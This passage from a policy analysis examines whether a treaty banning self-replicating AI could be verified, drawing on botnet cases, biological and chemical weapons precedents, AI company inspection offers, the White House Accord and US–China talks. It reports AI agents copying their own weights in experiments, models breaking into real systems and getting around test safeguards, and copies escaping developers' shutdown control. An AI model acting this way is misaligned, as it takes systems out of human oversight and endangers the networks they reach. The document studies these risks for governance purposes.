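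Cleaning up devices would be a very inefficient way to stop the growth. If the number of copies doubled every three days, defenders would have to remove about a fifth of them every day just to keep the number steady. Conficker infections took about two years to halve. Closing the flaw the replicator spreads through is much more effective, because it protects devices that have not yet been reached. After Synthient published its research on Kimwolf, dozens of companies fixed the networks through which Kimwolf was spreading.

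### Who released it?

Finding a replicator on a country's territory is almost no evidence that its government broke a promise. XLab found Kimwolf in 222 countries and regions, with about 15% of the infected devices in Brazil, 13% in India and 10% in the United States, but those governments were not responsible for it. To prove a violation of a conduct ban, investigators would have to show that officials started the replicator or knowingly let someone else start it.

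A captured copy might contain useful evidence. In the Palisade experiments, the agents copied their instructions along with their weights, so investigators could perhaps read the order that started the replication. But whoever released the system could write a misleading order, and later copies could change it. The model's origin would also be weak evidence of who released it. In Palisade's test across four countries, American researchers used a Chinese model.

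Investigators have sometimes identified the people behind a botnet. In May 2026, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa on suspicion of running the Kimwolf botnet. Krebs (2026) reports that American investigators had used legal orders to obtain internet addresses, account details, payments and messages that connected him to it. By Krebs's account, he had done little to keep his criminal identity separate from his real one. An intelligence service would be more careful, and its government would not hand over the records.

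Nobody had publicly identified Conficker's author when the Rendon Group published its study. The first version checked for a Ukrainian keyboard, which led some analysts to suspect somebody in Ukraine. Others suspected a state because the worm was so sophisticated, but there was little public evidence for that. Some researchers also feared that another government could take over the network, in which case proof of who controlled it would not have shown who created it. XCPE was easier to attribute because the malicious software came with the product, but evidence against a Chinese manufacturer is not evidence that the Chinese government approved.

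These difficulties are a reason to require governments to report replicators and help remove them, whoever released them. A government that found one would have to warn the others within a day, share a copy with approved laboratories and say how it was spreading. Every member would then have to make companies in its jurisdiction fix the security flaw the replicator was using, block downloads of its files and preserve their records. Proving that a state had broken these rules would be much easier than proving who released the replicator, because other governments would need to show only that the state had received a warning and not acted, or had known about a replicator and not reported it.

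Rivals have cooperated on this kind of work before. The Conficker volunteers got help from registries around the world without knowing who had written the worm. When the US Justice Department announced the seizure of Kimwolf's infrastructure, it thanked the Chinese team XLab alongside Google and Amazon's cloud business. Companies also sometimes report on themselves. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems. Axios notes that the company had been testing them without the extra safeguards on its public products, a detail other laboratories would want to know.

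Information sharing would not be reliable unless it were required. XLab complained that little information about Kimwolf was public while unknown parties were quietly attacking Kimwolf's servers, and it published its own findings partly to change that. A state that had secretly released a replicator could still join the clean-up and avoid blame, but it would have to help remove its own copies or risk another member noticing that it had not.

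## Would the governments concerned accept inspection?

Companies, armed forces and a change of US president all worked against the Biological Weapons Convention's verification protocol in 2001. For AI, the commercial obstacle looks smaller because some leading companies have asked for outside evaluators, but the military and political obstacles remain. No agreement between the United States and China allows either to inspect anything connected with AI in the other.

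### Companies that invite evaluators in

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI and proposed three steps. Companies would admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Democratic governments and the industry would control the pace of development together. The United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that evaluators have since begun work at Anthropic, and he wants a law to require them at other frontier companies.

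The drug industry, by contrast, opposed inspection and helped turn the United States against the Protocol. Drug companies had little to gain from the agreement because none of them worried that a competitor was secretly making anthrax.

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, describes the AI companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Inspection could provide that assurance, so the companies' interest in it is more believable than if they offered it purely out of public spirit.

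However, this motive applies much less to a replication ban than to a slowdown. A company that stops its models from copying themselves loses little to a competitor that doesn't, so it has less reason to want the competitor inspected. Its main reason would be fear that an accident would harm the whole industry.

Anthropic's offer also falls short of what a treaty would require. The company made it voluntarily and could withdraw it, and the evaluators don't work for a foreign government. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which gives little reason to think that Chinese inspectors would be welcome. So AI companies have accepted visitors comparable to the domestic regulators that already inspected drug companies, but not foreign experts like the Russians whom Pfizer reluctantly admitted.

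Financial risk could make AI companies more cautious about inspection. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. An inspector's report that a model had escaped could be extremely expensive for a listed company, so the company would want a say in what inspectors published.

Critics suspect a different commercial motive, *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gets rules written to suit itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to this accusation. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had made the accusation against Amodei's November plan.

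The accusation of self-interest is fairly weak against placing evaluators inside the largest companies, since those companies would bear the cost, but it is more serious against a replication ban. The models that have copied their own weights in tests are open-weight, so a strict ban might restrict their release. That could help Anthropic and OpenAI, which earn most of their money from competing closed models. A restriction could still be justified, but governments should not let the companies that would profit from it decide where it applies.

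### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to check again, and have an independent committee of its board receive all the reports.

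The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. A model would clearly violate this if it broke into another machine to install a copy of itself, but it might not if it rented a server with its owner's credit card.

Under the deadlines the companies accepted on 3 December, each is to have its internal team and auditor by 31 December and minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each will also "aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no deadline applies to the auditors' work itself.

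The Accord creates no legal duties. Mascellino reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies rather than regulating them. But the signatories left open the possibility of making the measures law later.

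Even a thorough audit under the Accord would not be international verification. The auditor reports to the company's own board. The Chinese government cannot choose the auditor, question it or demand its findings. It would also have reason to doubt any findings it saw, because Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the American task force overseeing the Accord. The armed forces and intelligence agencies are not parties to the Accord, and neither are Microsoft and Amazon, which run two of the largest cloud businesses.

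Domestic audits could still provide groundwork for a treaty. In nuclear inspection, each government keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and international inspectors compare them with what they find on site. AI auditors could prepare similar accounts, but the American government would have to let foreigners repeat some of the checks, and the Accord doesn't commit it to that.

In 2001, American officials objected to the particular system of visits in the draft Protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. The current administration is unwilling even to impose rules on American companies, so a treaty on AI replication would face an obstacle before inspection was discussed. But American policy on verifying the Convention changed three times between 1991 and 2022, so the administration's position is weak evidence of what its successor would accept. A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds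 vote in the Senate.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The Chinese government's public position sounds more favourable to a ban. At the White House on 24 September, Xi Jinping urged that AI remain "under human control", while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). A replication ban would fit Xi's principle well, because an AI system that copies itself without permission is hardly under human control. But the principle does not show whether China would accept foreign inspection.

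Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that the American and Chinese governments had just held their first AI dialogue, even though Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. The main result was an agreement to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Amodei calls this channel an incident-reporting hotline and cites a White House fact sheet for it, so the commitment exists in writing at least on the American side.

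Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work. Two years earlier, President Biden and Xi had affirmed the narrower principle that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing.

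The hotline is more relevant to replication than the military understanding is, but it gives neither side a right to check anything. A government embarrassed by an escape could choose not to call. Verifying the military understanding would be difficult in the same way as verifying a replication ban, because an outsider who sees a missile strike can't tell whether a person approved it.

Negotiations on inspection would probably run into three disputes with China, one of them over chips. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while denying it advanced chips, and a registry showing where every chip is would help with both. Chinese officials are already suspicious. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in its H20 chips, after American lawmakers had proposed that exported chips report their location. During the Protocol talks,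 China wanted to abolish the Australia Group's controls on biological equipment, and it could well demand an end to chip controls in return for inspection.

Another dispute would concern open-weight models. Roytburg writes that the Chinese government is courting other countries with open-source AI, so it would lose influence if a treaty restricted the release of these models. American companies would lose less, since their most capable models are mostly closed.

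The remaining dispute would be over access to military sites, an issue the American and Russian governments never settled in the 1990s. China has no comparable record of admitting foreign experts to search for secret AI work, so it is hard to judge whether its government would accept inspection.

### The Call for Control and the Paris Call

Other governments have gone further, at least in writing. In the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models of September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of companies' models before release, by evaluators with "sufficient access". They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems reach agreed levels of ability.

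The Paris Call followed on 9 November, signed by nine national leaders and nine companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. The signatories promise common methods for evaluating models, protected channels for whistleblowers, and faster sharing of information about "AI control incidents", including between governments. Whistleblowers and incident reports would both help verify a replication ban.

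Neither text mentions replication, but the September signatories mention AI systems that got around test safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and the Paris signatories list "loss of control" among the risks to evaluate. In the Paris commitment closest to the problem, developers promise mechanisms that can shut down models "within their control". This would not cover an escaped copy, which is by definition outside their control.

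The Paris text is also weaker on institutions. Its signatories agreed only that it was worth exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Developers are to support independent evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", which a company could satisfy without changing anything. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, which initiated the main campaign for AI red lines, thinks the text is too weak.

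The weaker text did attract some governments that had stayed out in September.

| Governments | September Call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway | Signed | Signed |
| Australia, Germany, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, the United Arab Emirates and nine others | Signed | Did not sign |
| Britain, France, Japan, Sierra Leone | Did not sign at publication | Signed |
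| The United States, China, India, Russia | Did not sign at publication | Did not sign |

The governments in the last row matter most for inspection. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15%. Even if all the signatories of both texts agreed to inspections, inspectors could enter only a small share of the world's big AI data centres. The Protocol had a similar problem, because one government's refusal was enough to end the talks.

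The signatories have some influence over the other governments. The Netherlands and Japan make machines that chip factories cannot easily get elsewhere, and they could make sales conditional on tracking the chips. That would help a registry, but it would also strengthen China's suspicion that verification is a form of export control.

### Does any government want a system it cannot control?

Supporters of a replication ban can argue that it should be easier to agree on than most arms control, because no government gains from an AI system that nobody controls. Unlike a missile, which serves the country that owns it, a runaway AI system might attack its own country's banks and hospitals first.

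People made much the same argument about biological weapons. When President Nixon renounced them in 1969, he said they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The argument probably made governments more willing to sign the Convention. But the Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme soon afterwards, because its officials evidently thought they could control what they were making.

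A government might expect to benefit from AI that can replicate itself. Stuxnet, a self-copying computer worm that journalists have traced to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010 and then turned up on computers in many other countries. Its makers wanted it to spread by itself, but within limits they had chosen. An AI agent that could find its own way through an enemy's networks would be far more useful to an intelligence service, which might trust a built-in shutdown command more than it should. So the argument that governments would accept inspection because they share the danger is convincing for accidents but much less so for cyber weapons.

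Inspection may be less necessary where a government truly fears runaway AI copies, because it will guard its model weights whatever its rivals do. Other governments would worry mainly about whether it can guard them well, and it has less to lose by showing them its safeguards than by letting them search for violations.

The fear that a rival would cheat is also weaker here than for limits on training. If the United States stopped training larger models and China secretly continued, China could take the lead. If the United States only prevented unauthorised copying and China didn't, American companies could go on developing new models at nearly the same speed. A conduct ban or a duty of care is therefore easier to accept without much trust. A capability ban is different, because it could stop a country from building its best coding agents.

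However, inspection could reveal how much computing the armed forces have and which weapons or intelligence systems depend on AI. Exempting military sites would avoid this, but would keep inspectors out of the places where a government would most likely build a self-spreading cyber weapon.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory, including a military one, with managed access to protect secrets. But no member used that right in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may have accepted the provision partly because they expected such inspections to be rare.

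The decision also depends on how well inspection works. Suppose a government sees a 2% chance each year that a system will escape from its rival's data centres and do it $500 billion of damage. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so inspections that cut the risk by a quarter are worth $2.5 billion a year to that government, and inspections that cut it by three-quarters are worth $7.5 billion. A defence ministry could easily value its secrets at more than the lower figure. Weak inspections may therefore be no easier to agree on than strong ones, because a government may give up nearly as many secrets for much less protection.

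### Could the United States and China go first?

An agreement between the two countries would cover most of the world's large AI data centres and avoid the kind of consensus rule that held up the Protocol. It would also let them try out inspection before asking other countries to accept it.

Chemical weapons provide a good precedent. In September 1989, the American and Soviet governments agreed in Wyoming to exchange data on their chemical stockpiles and visit each other's sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature a little over three years later. American officials later doubted that Russia's figures were complete, but by then both sides had experience of visits.

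Private talks between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1971 left other countries with a weaker Biological Weapons Convention. If two governments with large military AI programmes also negotiated privately, they might exempt those programmes and then present the exemption to other countries as settled.

An agreement between the United States and China would also miss a great deal of replication, because open-weight models can run anywhere. The two governments could still deal with much of the danger at its source, because their companies develop most of the leading models.

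The two governments could start by agreeing to use the hotline for the one-day warnings and shared samples that a wider treaty would require. They could then run a joint exercise with a harmless program to test whether the warnings reached people able to act on them. After that, each could open one civilian data centre to the other's experts, with the company's consent and months of the kind of preparation that made the Russian visit to Evans Medical go smoothly. None of this would need new law or access to a military site, so either president could agree to it while opposing AI regulation at home.

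Other countries could join later through a smaller forum than the UN, such as the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China, India and Russia. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20.
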